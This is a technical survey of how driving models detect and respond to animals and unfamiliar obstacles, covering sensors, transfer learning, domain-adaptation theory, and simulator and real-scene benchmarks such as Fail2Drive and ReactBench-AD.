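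A thermal camera has the clearest advantage in finding a warm animal on a cold night. Suppose it has 640 pixels across a 30° view. A deer 1.2 m long and 100 m away is then about 15 pixels wide, which is small but may be enough to detect as a warm shape. At that distance the deer is well beyond the reach of dipped headlights, and a car that detects it there and needs 62 m to stop has 38 m to spare. The contrast shrinks on a summer evening, when the tarmac is still warm. The camera also has to be outside the cabin or behind a special window, because ordinary windscreen glass blocks the wavelengths most thermal cameras use.

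Radar measures distance, which a thermal camera can't do directly, and it works in fog. Schneider and colleagues' wildlife detection system combines the two sensors. Radar can also improve an ordinary camera's distance estimates. In *Strategies Towards Reliable Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving*, Gasperini (2024) used it as an additional training signal for networks that estimate the depth of moving objects from a single camera.

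The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. If each sensor detects 90% of animals and their misses are independent, a car that responds to either one detects 99% of animals but also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Requiring both to agree removes most false alarms but reduces detection to 81%. A system can require agreement before braking hard and slow down early when either sensor reports an animal. An operator can also restrict driving after dark, as Tesla has done with its night service.

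## What transfer learning carries over from other data

An open-vocabulary detector can find a llama without labelled driving examples because it learned from captioned photographs. Transfer learning is the broader practice of reusing a network trained on one body of data for a different task or setting. This could greatly reduce the number of animals a company has to film, if what the network has learned about animals also affects how the car drives.

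### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen features

Transfer learning starts with pretraining on a large general collection, often millions of internet images. CLIP and DINO are two widely used families of pretrained networks. CLIP learned from images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone, by producing similar outputs for different views of the same picture. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) notes that the features of both transfer well to other tasks.

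A pretrained network turns each patch of an image into features, and a smaller network, called the head, turns the features into bounding boxes or a planned path. Engineers can freeze the pretrained weights and train only the head, or they can also fine-tune some or all of the pretrained weights.

Fine-tuning can improve accuracy quickly. In *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Reda, El sheimy and Moussa (2026) tested COCO-pretrained detectors on KITTI's road images. One detector, RT-DETR-L, had an average precision of 34.3% before fine-tuning, 61.7% after ten passes through the KITTI training images and 79.1% after 100. But KITTI's labels cover traffic but not animals, and engineers usually replace a detector's output layer when they change its class list, so a detector fine-tuned this way may lose the cow and horse classes it had from COCO.

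A training set of millions of internet images probably includes many of moose. A network trained to match those images with captions, or to distinguish them from other images, needs features that respond to antlers, long legs and a heavy body. A moose on a road will then produce features similar to those of a deer or a horse, even if no driving dataset contains a moose.

The head still has to learn how to use those features, so a network can represent an animal well and have no learned response to it. In a simplified example, where features separate more neatly than in real networks, the head computes a braking score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. The feature z₁ is large for anything upright on the road, and z₂ is large only for antlers. Each training step changes w₂ in proportion to z₂. If the driving data contain no antlers, z₂ stays near zero and w₂ keeps roughly its initial value. The car will then brake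 for a moose only if the moose also produces a large z₁, which the head has learned to use from pedestrians and cars.

### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can perform in a new setting. Let S be the old setting, such as city streets, and T the new one, such as country lanes. The model answers a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patch of road is clear. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the amount of data grows,

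error in T ≤ error in S + ½·d(S,T) + λ

The distance d depends on the class of models the engineers choose from. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the inputs in S and some share of those in T, and d is twice the largest difference between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors in S and T that any single model in the class can achieve.

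The proof compares the trained model h with h*, the model that achieves λ. In T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½·d higher in T than in S, and in S they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in T is therefore at most its error in S, plus ½·d, plus the errors of h* in S and T, which add up to λ.

If a model is wrong on 2% of city patches, with ½·d = 0.15 and λ = 0.03, its error on country lanes is at most 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.20, or 20%. The actual error could still be 2%, because the bound gives only a worst case.

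Engineers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell images of the two settings apart. In the simplest version, if it misclassifies a share e of each set, then d = 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that does no better than guessing gives a distance of 0. One that is wrong only 5% of the time gives ½·d = 0.9, which puts the bound on the error rate above 90% and makes it useless. City streets and country lanes look different enough that a classifier could well be this accurate. Frozen features may help, because the head works only with those features. If they respond more to objects than to scenery or weather, the distance may be smaller. If they also separate animals from tarmac in both settings, λ may be small too.

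The bound also covers only average error, which rare animals barely affect, and engineers cannot measure λ without labels from the new setting.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without such labels, neither a small distance nor a small λ is enough by itself to guarantee success, whatever the learning method. In one of their examples, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. Points from the old setting, where the answer is always "no", alternate with points from the new setting, where it is always "yes". The available models can only split the line in one place. The distance between the two sets is tiny, yet a model that is right about every old point is wrong about nearly every new one. Something similar could happen on a road if a moose's features fell among those of roadside bushes.

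A few labelled images from the new setting help. The first of the two papers also analyses training on a weighted average of the two errors, with weight α on the new setting. This average differs from the error in the new setting by at most (1 − α)(½·d + λ). If the bracketed sum is 0.2, putting 75% of the weight on the new setting reduces the largest possible difference from 20 percentage points to 5. But a small dataset from the new setting gives a noisier estimate of the error there, so the best weight depends on how many images it contains.

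### Training in summer, testing in snow and with animals

Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, trained a driving network in a single condition, a dry rural road in summer daylight with other cars, and tested it in 14 others. They used a simulator built from about two hours of real driving in varied conditions. During training, software that knew the true positions of the lane and obstacles supplied the correct steering and acceleration. The network processes each camera image in four steps:

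1. BLIP-2, a frozen network pretrained on images and text, divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches.
2. The software computes features for one patch at a time, restricting BLIP-2's attention to the area around that patch. This preserves information about where things are.
3. It keeps a random half of the patches and replaces the features of the others with zeros, without moving the ones it keeps.
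4. A smaller network turns the result into steering and acceleration. This is the only part that the researchers trained.

The random selection is the new step. Features from different patches overlap a lot, and 17 of 64 statistical components accounted for 90% of their variation. Mallak and colleagues argue that a network given all this repeated information learns coincidental patterns that don't hold in new conditions. When it is given a different random half each time, it has to rely on evidence that appears in many patches.

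The rest of the method comes from *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023). The 2026 study uses the same test conditions and repeats the 2023 scores for the older methods. Each score is the average share of a roughly 20-second run that the car completes before it leaves its lane, hits or nearly hits something, or points more than 30° away from the lane direction.

| Test condition | No pretraining | Drive Anywhere | Random patches |
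|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rural, summer night, cars | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Rural, summer night, animals | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Rural, snow, cars | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rural, snow, animals | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Urban, dry summer day, cars | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Urban, dry summer day, animals | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Average of all 14 new conditions | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

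The researchers tested animals in seven of the 14 new conditions and cars of types that were not in the training set in the other seven. With random patches, the average score was 0.91 with cars and 0.90 with animals, while the network without pretraining averaged 0.55 with both. Replacing a car with an animal made almost no difference even without pretraining on general photographs, so pretraining helped mainly with snow, darkness and city streets.

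One possible reason is that all the networks had learned to steer around anything that stood out from the road. The score may also be too coarse to show a difference, because it combines lane-keeping with collisions and does not give the share of animals hit. The results list the obstacles only as "animal", not by species.

The choice of pretrained network also mattered. Without random selection, DINO features scored 0.59 for animals on a rural road at night, compared with 0.85 for BLIP-2 in Drive Anywhere. Random selection raised the DINO score only to 0.65.

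Dropping patches could make distant animals harder to detect. The camera on the researchers' test car has a 130° view and produces images 960 pixels wide, so a deer 60 m away is only four or five pixels long and probably falls within one patch. The software discards that patch in half the frames, although neighbouring patches may still carry some information about the deer.

Dropping patches makes the system faster. Mallak and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.4 times, but they appear to have added together the percentage gains of separate stages. The processing times they list give a speed-up of about 1.9 times.

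Both teams also drove a real car. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested theirs on a rural track, two years after recording their training data in summer. They placed obstacles on the track that were not in the training data, namely a pedestrian, a roadblock, a cone, a chair and a toy house, but no animals. The network without pretraining failed in 46 of 50 trials with these obstacles, and Drive Anywhere failed in one. However, Drive Anywhere processed only about three frames per second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about 9 m between frames. In 2026, Mallak and colleagues' car followed a rural road in a park and drove through an underground garage, where it avoided cones and boxes.

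Because BLIP-2 relates images to text, Drive Anywhere could also create training examples from words. The software finds patches that match one description, such as "tree", and replaces their features with those of another, such as "house". In principle, engineers could replace a car with a deer without a picture of a deer. This technique improved the average score by about 5% in 2023, but made results worse on rural roads at night, where one of the descriptions it replaced was "dark". In 2026, it added 1.7% to the random-patch system's score.

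The same technique exposed a flaw in the simulated tests. When the car strayed far from the centre of its lane, the simulator had no recorded image to show and filled the gap with black. The network had learned to steer back using these black areas, which don't exist on a real road.

### Changing only the appearance of a scene

Snow and darkness change how a road looks, but a new place also changes its layout. To separate these effects, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created the navdream benchmark in *The Constant Eye*. They used an image generator to redraw each of 2,304 real city scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, dust and motion blur. The road layout, objects and correct path stayed almost exactly the same, so any fall in a driving model's score came mainly from the change in appearance.

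The study tested three models. LTF outputs a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a rough path in steps, and GTRS-Dense scores a long list of candidate paths. The study compared three versions of each model: one with the original image network, one that had also trained on five of the styles, and one that used a frozen DINOv3 network and had trained on none of the styles. The table gives the fall in planning score on the other five styles.

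| Driving model | Original network | Also trained on altered images | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

DINOv3 differs from the original networks in design and pretraining data as well as in being frozen. A second experiment isolated the effect of freezing by comparing frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same smaller DINOv3 network. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original scenes, but on the altered scenes the frozen version fell to 84.5 and the fine-tuned version to 79.9. Fine-tuning therefore removed much of the robustness that pretraining had provided, and a test on the original scenes alone would not have revealed this loss.

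Freezing a pretrained network is not enough if its features are weak. *FROST-Drive* (2026) compares three image networks on Waymo's end-to-end driving data. A frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, did worse than a fine-tuned one. A frozen network from a vision-language model with 72 billion weights did better than both. *DriveZero* (2026) trains one network to reproduce the frozen features of several pretrained networks, because no single one captures everything driving requires. It then discards the originals.

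Navdream adds no new objects, so it cannot show whether a car would avoid a moose. Testing that requires changing what is in the scene, as *Fail2Drive* (2026) does by replacing simulated pedestrians with animals. Pretraining does not guarantee success on such tests. For example, SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, does much worse when simulated obstacles are unfamiliar.

### Learning to detect cassowaries in Queensland

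In a field trial in Far North Queensland, pretrained networks helped a detector learn to recognise cassowaries, starting with almost no pictures of them. Cassowaries are large, endangered flightless birds, and vehicles are a serious threat to them. For *Endangered Alert*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2024) installed roadside cameras that switched on a warning sign when they detected a cassowary. The cameras recorded more than 60,000 vehicles a week but only about 17 cassowaries.

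The researchers began with 89 colour and 7 thermal images from the web, then built and improved the detector as follows:

1. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, located the birds in these images. A second pretrained network outlined them, and software pasted them into pictures of the site to make composite training images.
2. The researchers used these images to fine-tune YOLOv8, a fast detector pretrained on COCO. They trained the last half of its layers and froze the rest.
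3. The roadside computer ran this detector and uploaded about 1.5% of the recorded data, mostly images in which it had reported a cassowary, rightly or wrongly.
4. OWL-ViT labelled the uploaded images automatically, with a high confidence threshold to limit mistakes. The researchers then retrained the detector, and they repeated the last two steps through nine versions.

To help OWL-ViT find a bird it recognised poorly, the software also searched for related terms such as "flightless bird" and "black ratite". This raised the average precision of its labels on the field images from 68% to 80%. In a separate test on everyday photographs, related terms improved results for 17 of 19 classes but worsened them for sheep and cows. The terms for sheep included "llama" and "ibex", which led to false detections.

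Li and colleagues tested every version on the same field images, with a threshold that kept false alarms below 0.4% of images without cassowaries.

| Version (2024) | Detected within 100 m | Detected at 100 to 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, composites only | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 18 March | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| 8 April | 54.5% | 17.1% |
| 26 April | 73.7% | 29.9% |
| 18 June | 78.5% | 30.0% |

The first version missed almost every cassowary, even though it was pretrained on COCO and trained on composite images of cassowaries on that road. Most of the improvement came from real images of the birds there. Pretraining still made this possible, because a pretrained network labelled the real images without human help.

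During a 62-day trial on the live road, the 26 April version detected 194 cassowary appearances, missed 6 and raised 59 false alarms, fewer than one a day. Its detection rate of 97% was much higher than its rate for single images because the system combined results over time and from several cameras. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers' list of appearances started from what their detectors had reported and could leave out birds that every version missed. False alarms rose slightly in June, when the weather no longer matched the March and April training images.

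A car has a harder task than a fixed camera. The roadside system recorded the same stretch of road for months and could track a bird for as long as it stayed in view, while a car at 100 km/h covers 100 m in less than four seconds and its background keeps changing. The method could still suit a company with many cars in one region, because a sighting by one car could supply training images for the whole fleet. But, like Waymo's rule-based search of its logs, it can't collect examples of an animal that the detector never detects.

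### Questions about animals on the road

Vision-language models can name an animal and describe what it is doing, so researchers can test their pretraining directly. For *AniDriveQA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 12,820 images of animals in driving scenes from 236 online videos. They asked eight open models to identify the species, classify the animal's behaviour (such as standing still or crossing the road), describe the scene and suggest how to drive.

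| Model | Species correct | Behaviour correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 77% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 59% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on AniDriveQA | 74% | 87% |

The other five models correctly identified 48% to 59% of species and 8% to 67% of behaviours. All eight models are fairly small, with about 7 to 14 billion weights, and date from early 2025 or before, so larger and newer models may do much better.

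LLaVA's 12% score for behaviour probably understates its ability to recognise animal behaviour. Fine-tuning it on CODA-LM, a set of driving questions with fewer than 500 animal images, raised its behaviour score to 77% but lowered its species score from 47% to 42%. With so few animal images, the model probably learned how to answer questions about driving scenes rather than much about how animals move. Species recognition improved only when the fine-tuning data contained many animals.

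The gain from fine-tuning on AniDriveQA may be smaller than reported. The researchers put half the images in the training set and half in the test set, but do not say whether they kept frames from the same video together. With an average of 54 images per video, a random split would put nearly identical images in both sets. The images are also easier than those a car's camera would capture, because the researchers kept only frames in which existing detectors had found an animal.

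The scores for driving advice are weaker evidence still. A large Qwen model wrote the reference answers, so the Qwen model in the test may have had an advantage, although another model and human reviewers checked the answers. A third language model graded the written answers. Its grades correlated at only 0.13 to 0.43 with those of two human raters, whose grades correlated with each other at 0.39 to 0.60. The paper also gives two different scores for LLaVA's driving suggestions before fine-tuning, 52 and 61 out of 100, so the improvement to 68 is either 16 points or 7. The scores measure only written advice, and a driving model that describes an animal correctly may need further training before it brakes for it.

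## Simulator tests of driving models with unfamiliar obstacles

Researchers need a closed-loop test to find out whether a model brakes for an animal, because the car moves and replans as the scene changes. An open-loop test, such as Waymo's comparison with rated paths, only scores one planned path against a fixed scene. Closed-loop tests with hazards mostly take place in simulators, where a collision harms nobody.

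*Fail2Drive*, which researchers in Tübingen released in April 2026, is a closed-loop test of driving models in unfamiliar situations. It runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many research groups use for both training and testing. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly tested models on the kinds of scenario they had trained on, so a model could score well by memorising them.

### Pairs of routes with one difference

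The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair run through the same place in the same traffic, but one has a standard CARLA scenario (or none) and the other has one unfamiliar change. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on one route and a deer crosses at the same place on the other. The routes are 219 m long on average and lie in a simulated area of 100 km² with housing, industry and some rural roads.

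The changes fall into 17 scenario classes, in four groups:

| Group | Scenario classes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New reason to slow down | Animal crossing, ordinary car taking priority at a junction, car braking without brake lights, partly covered stop sign, pedestrian stepping out from behind an unfamiliar object | Slow down or stop |
| New obstacle to steer round | Oddly parked vehicle, altered roadworks, unfamiliar objects in the lane | Steer round it |
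| New behaviour | People walking in the lane, fully blocked road, wall across the road, pedestrian crossing beside roadworks | Follow slowly, or stop and wait |
| Distraction | Roadworks beside the road or in the opposite lane, misleading pictures, objects with room to pass, crowd on the pavement | Carry on |

CARLA normally has no animals, so the researchers added 17 animated ones, including deer, zebras, pigs and crocodiles. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or objects, but allow pretraining on large real-world datasets and on general images and text. A driving model may therefore have learned about deer from other data, but not from the benchmark's animals.

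*AutoAgent0* (2026), a later system tested on the benchmark, sets out how the scoring works. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The success rate is stricter, because a single collision, traffic violation or timeout makes the whole route a failure. *Fail2Drive* also combines the two:

combined score = 2 · driving score · success rate / (driving score + success rate)

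On the shifted routes, the vision-language-action model SimLingo had a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, which gives a combined score of 62.2.

### Scores of seven learned models

The researchers ran seven learned models three times each, along with a rule-based driver:

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
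| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | True scene | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rate of the learned models fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. SimLingo had the largest drop among the models that drive from sensor data, despite its pretraining on images and text.

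The rule-based driver's score barely dropped, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. The score shows that a car can complete nearly all the routes, but not that the original rules would have handled them.

The size of the drop depended mainly on the kind of response needed. The next table gives the combined scores of the four strongest models on the shifted routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

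| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reason to slow down | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| New obstacle to steer round | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
| Distraction | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

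The models had learned to slow down for pedestrians, cars and stop signs, and they mostly slowed down for things that looked different too. They were much worse at steering round unfamiliar obstacles, but they also struggled to steer round obstacles on the familiar routes.

The 53.6% drop is harder to interpret because the routes in these pairs require different manoeuvres. For the blocked road, the wall and the people in the lane, the familiar route has no scenario. For the last class, it has roadworks but no pedestrian. The drop therefore reflects both novelty and the ordinary difficulty of stopping or following slowly. A fairer comparison might pair people walking in the lane with a slow cyclist, which would show how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar road user.

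### Animals crossing and people walking ahead

HiP-AD and TransFuser++ both detect objects and plan a path. They were more likely to respond correctly to animals with a roughly human structure, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs, and drew the bounding box around them. Compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles were often misclassified or missed, much as a closed-set detector treats an animal that isn't one of its classes.

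On a country road, this might mean a better response to a deer than to a wild boar or a badger. But *Fail2Drive* describes these differences only in words, without a score for each species. The 7.2% average also covers stop signs, brake lights and junctions, so the drop for animals alone could be larger. The animals replace pedestrians in an existing crossing scenario, which tests unfamiliar appearance more than unfamiliar movement. A model that stops for a simulated deer may still misjudge one that turns back halfway across the road.

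The models did worse with people walking in the lane. The car should follow at a safe distance or overtake when there is room. The models could follow vehicles, but this skill did not transfer to people on foot. The models often came too close and hit walkers who paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of these runs, and its combined score was 19.7, against 98.5 on the same roads without walkers. It often planned to slow down, but its written output described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

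This situation is common on lanes without a pavement. A car must behave similarly when it follows a horse at walking pace until there is room to pass, although the benchmark does not include horse riders.

### Learned shortcuts

PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative drop in success of the seven models. Poor vision cannot explain its failures, because it receives the objects' true positions from the simulator. When the researchers removed the cones from a set of roadworks and left only the large warning sign, the model's combined score fell from 100 to 0. The model also swerved round a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would stand at CARLA's usual roadworks.

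These errors are examples of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that happens to accompany the correct answer in its training data. Suppose all the roadworks in the training data have cones. A network could then learn either of two rules:

| Scene | Rule: steer round anything blocking the lane | Rule: steer round where there are cones |
|---|---|---|
| Usual roadworks (training) | Steers round | Steers round |
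| Clear lane (training) | Carries on | Carries on |
| Roadworks without cones (test) | Steers round | Drives into them |
| Mailbox placed like a cone (test) | Carries on | Swerves |

Both rules produce the same paths in training, so they have the same loss and training does not favour the first. PlanT 2.0 behaved as if it followed the second rule in both tests. Better cameras would not correct this, but training on roadworks with and without cones could, because the two rules would then have different losses.

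Other models relied on different cues. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1 on the altered roadworks. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 also collided more often when an ordinary car took priority at a junction, apparently because only emergency vehicles take priority this way in standard CARLA scenarios.

Unfamiliar objects in the lane were the hardest obstacles to steer around. TransFuser++ scored 22.8 on them, and the other three strong models scored between 11 and 12. In one case, the object was obvious in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network did not draw a bounding box around it. Software that simply groups lidar points would probably have marked an object that large. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so a different graphical style is unlikely to be the main reason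 for the low scores.

On blocked roads, a model could also detect the obstacle and still not stop. Trucks, vans or hay bales closed the whole road and were removed after 60 seconds. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed. Its combined score still fell less on these routes than PlanT 2.0's, by 26.7% compared with 69.5%. In standard CARLA training scenarios, a car can always get past an obstacle, so the models had no examples of waiting for one to move.

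All four models failed when a wall blocked the road, with scores falling from around 100 to 0. Four of the five walls carried a full-size picture of a road, which could fool a camera but not a distance sensor. TransFuser++ still hit these walls, although it uses lidar to measure distance.

### How far the results apply to real roads

CARLA's images are only partly realistic. *Fail2Drive* limits its claims to simulation, but it argues that a model must be robust in CARLA before it can be robust on real roads. That is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, but a model trained on real images might fail in the simulator only because the images look artificial.

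Training in the simulator may also make shortcuts more common. CARLA reuses a small set of objects and scripted situations, so a cone or a warning sign can predict the correct path almost perfectly. Such cues are less reliable on real roads, where roadworks vary more. But real driving data also have regularities, and a company whose cars have rarely waited behind livestock could face a similar problem. The simulator results show how such a failure can arise, but the 22.8% drop is not a reliable estimate for cars on real roads.

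The small number of routes is another limit. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, so a striking result for one scenario may depend on a handful of places. Each short route also tests only one event, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify but reveals little about errors that build up over a journey. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimLingo's driving score is 85 on a benchmark of short routes and 22 on one with routes about ten times as long. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, since a longer route gives more opportunities for penalties and the second benchmark also penalises slow driving.

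Tests in other simulators could show whether the same pattern appears outside CARLA. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers 300 interactive scenarios covering eight types of unusual event, with a more detailed measure of collisions.

### Later models and added safety checks

The *Fail2Drive* project keeps a public leaderboard, and several groups have since published results on its benchmark. *BLUE* compares newer models. Of these, BridgeDrive, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, did best without any added system.

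| System | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| SimLingo, writing only when useful | 84.0% | 59.0% | 30% |
| SimLingo, trained on near-failures | 80.0% | 66.0% | 18% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| BridgeDrive with path checks and recovery | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10% |
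| BridgeDrive with added driving skills | 99.0% | 94.0% | 5% |

These papers extend the original finding to new models, but they mostly reuse the published scores for older models, so they are not independent replications. Small differences between models may also be due to chance, because a success rate near 60% on 100 routes has a sampling error of about 5 points. Comparing models on the same routes reduces this uncertainty somewhat.

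*BLUE* introduces a small network that decides when SimLingo should write a description before it plans. This written reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of the routes in a separate benchmark and made it worse on 23.6%. Using it selectively raised success on both familiar and shifted routes, but the relative drop between them hardly changed.

Zhong and colleagues reduced the drop by training SimLingo on its own mistakes. Their method works as follows:

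1. SimLingo drives CARLA's training routes while an expert program with access to the simulator's data monitors it.
2. In one set of runs, the expert takes over after SimLingo makes a mistake. Software then works out what SimLingo should have done in the two seconds before.
3. In another set, the expert takes over just before a collision becomes unavoidable.
4. The researchers fine-tune SimLingo on about 51,000 of these examples, mixed with some of its original training data.

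The original data contained few near-collisions, so SimLingo had few examples of how to avoid or recover from one. After the extra training, it slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, although the training routes had none. This suggests that training on familiar dangers can improve a model's response to new ones. The researchers also replaced the model's language network, which may have contributed to the improvement, although the two networks performed similarly in early tests.

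*AutoAgent0* leaves the driving model unchanged and checks its plans. A separate detector lists nearby objects, and fixed rules test whether each proposed path avoids collisions, makes progress and stays on the road. If every path fails, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or passing on one side. The same rules check the new path, and the car brakes if no path meets them.

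This raised BridgeDrive's success rate on shifted routes from 75.0% to 85.3%. It also nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals across the three driving models tested. However, the researchers had trained extra pedestrian and obstacle detectors in CARLA for these tests and did not measure how much those detectors contributed.

In the driving model SparseDriveV2, rule checks alone reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often stopped and did not find a way to continue. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though on a real road stopping is usually better than hitting an animal. The complete system raised success to 83.4%, and to 90.3% when it received true object positions, so detection errors caused some of its failures.

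The researchers also tried slowing the car when SparseDriveV2's scores for its candidate paths suggested uncertainty. The success rate fell from 63.8% to 46.3% on a subset of the routes. In one example with animals crossing, the uncertainty warning never triggered, so a driving model's own uncertainty may be a poor signal that it has encountered something unfamiliar.

The simulator pauses while the vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, which typically takes about four seconds. A real car at 100 km/h would travel more than 110 m in that time. The rule checks do not have to wait for the model, but the results do not show that the full system could respond in time on the road.

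The system in *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored highest, succeeding on 94% of shifted routes when used with BridgeDrive. It adds separate driving skills, such as passing an obstacle or judging a gap in traffic, and can combine a skill's speed with the driving model's steering. But the researchers had used AI coding agents to revise the skills after studying runs on 68 *Fail2Drive* routes. Although the networks' weights stayed fixed, the scenarios were no longer new to the system as a whole.

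Huang and colleagues also tested the system before they used *Fail2Drive* to revise it. Averaged over familiar and shifted routes, it raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.2% to 80.0%, and that of another driving model, AutoMoT, from 64.0% to 82.0%. The skills therefore helped in scenarios their developers had not yet worked on. Revisions based on the benchmark raised the success rates further, to 92.0% for SimLingo and 89.0% for AutoMoT.

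## Why a recognised hazard may not lead to braking

In a simulator test in *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue at full speed. The model had been trained in the same simulator. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the same failure in models trained on real driving, by adding obstacles to recorded scenes.

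### Adding obstacles to recorded scenes

The software creates each test in four steps:

1. It finds where the front bumper of the recording car was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later.
2. It places a standing pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s or a stationary car at that point, so the car would hit the object if it drove as recorded.
3. It draws the object and a soft shadow into the camera views and earlier frames where they would be visible, and hides any part that a nearer object would cover.
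4. The driving model plans one path from the original images and another from the edited ones.

The two sets of images differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference between the paths comes from the object. A standard detector found the object in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so the objects were easy to recognise.

The researchers score both paths in the edited scene. A path is safe if it causes no collision for which the car is at fault and, where map data exist, stays on the road. The main measure is

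safety gain = % of safe paths with the object visible − % of safe paths without it

For example, Alpamayo 1.5 was tested with a standing pedestrian placed two seconds ahead. When it received the original images, without the pedestrian, 2.3% of its paths happened to avoid the pedestrian's position. When the pedestrian was visible, 38.0% of its paths were safe.

The benchmark has 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used test set of recorded driving, and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. In these scenes, the car travels at between 5 and 40 km/h. Theodoridis and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models (NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and two world-action models (DriveWAM and SimWAM).

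### Weak reactions in all six models

The table gives the safety gain, in percentage points, for objects two seconds ahead, where the models generally did best.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, PhysicalAI-AV | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
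| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, where 62% of paths were still unsafe. The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM because it lacks some of the cameras they were trained with, but the other four models were trained on NAVSIM data and did much worse. In 35% of the cases where a crossing pedestrian appeared, AutoVLA's path moved by less than 5 cm on average.

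The cars had enough room to stop. At speed v, an object τ seconds ahead is about v·τ metres away, so stopping just before it requires

deceleration = v² / (2·v·τ) = v / (2τ)

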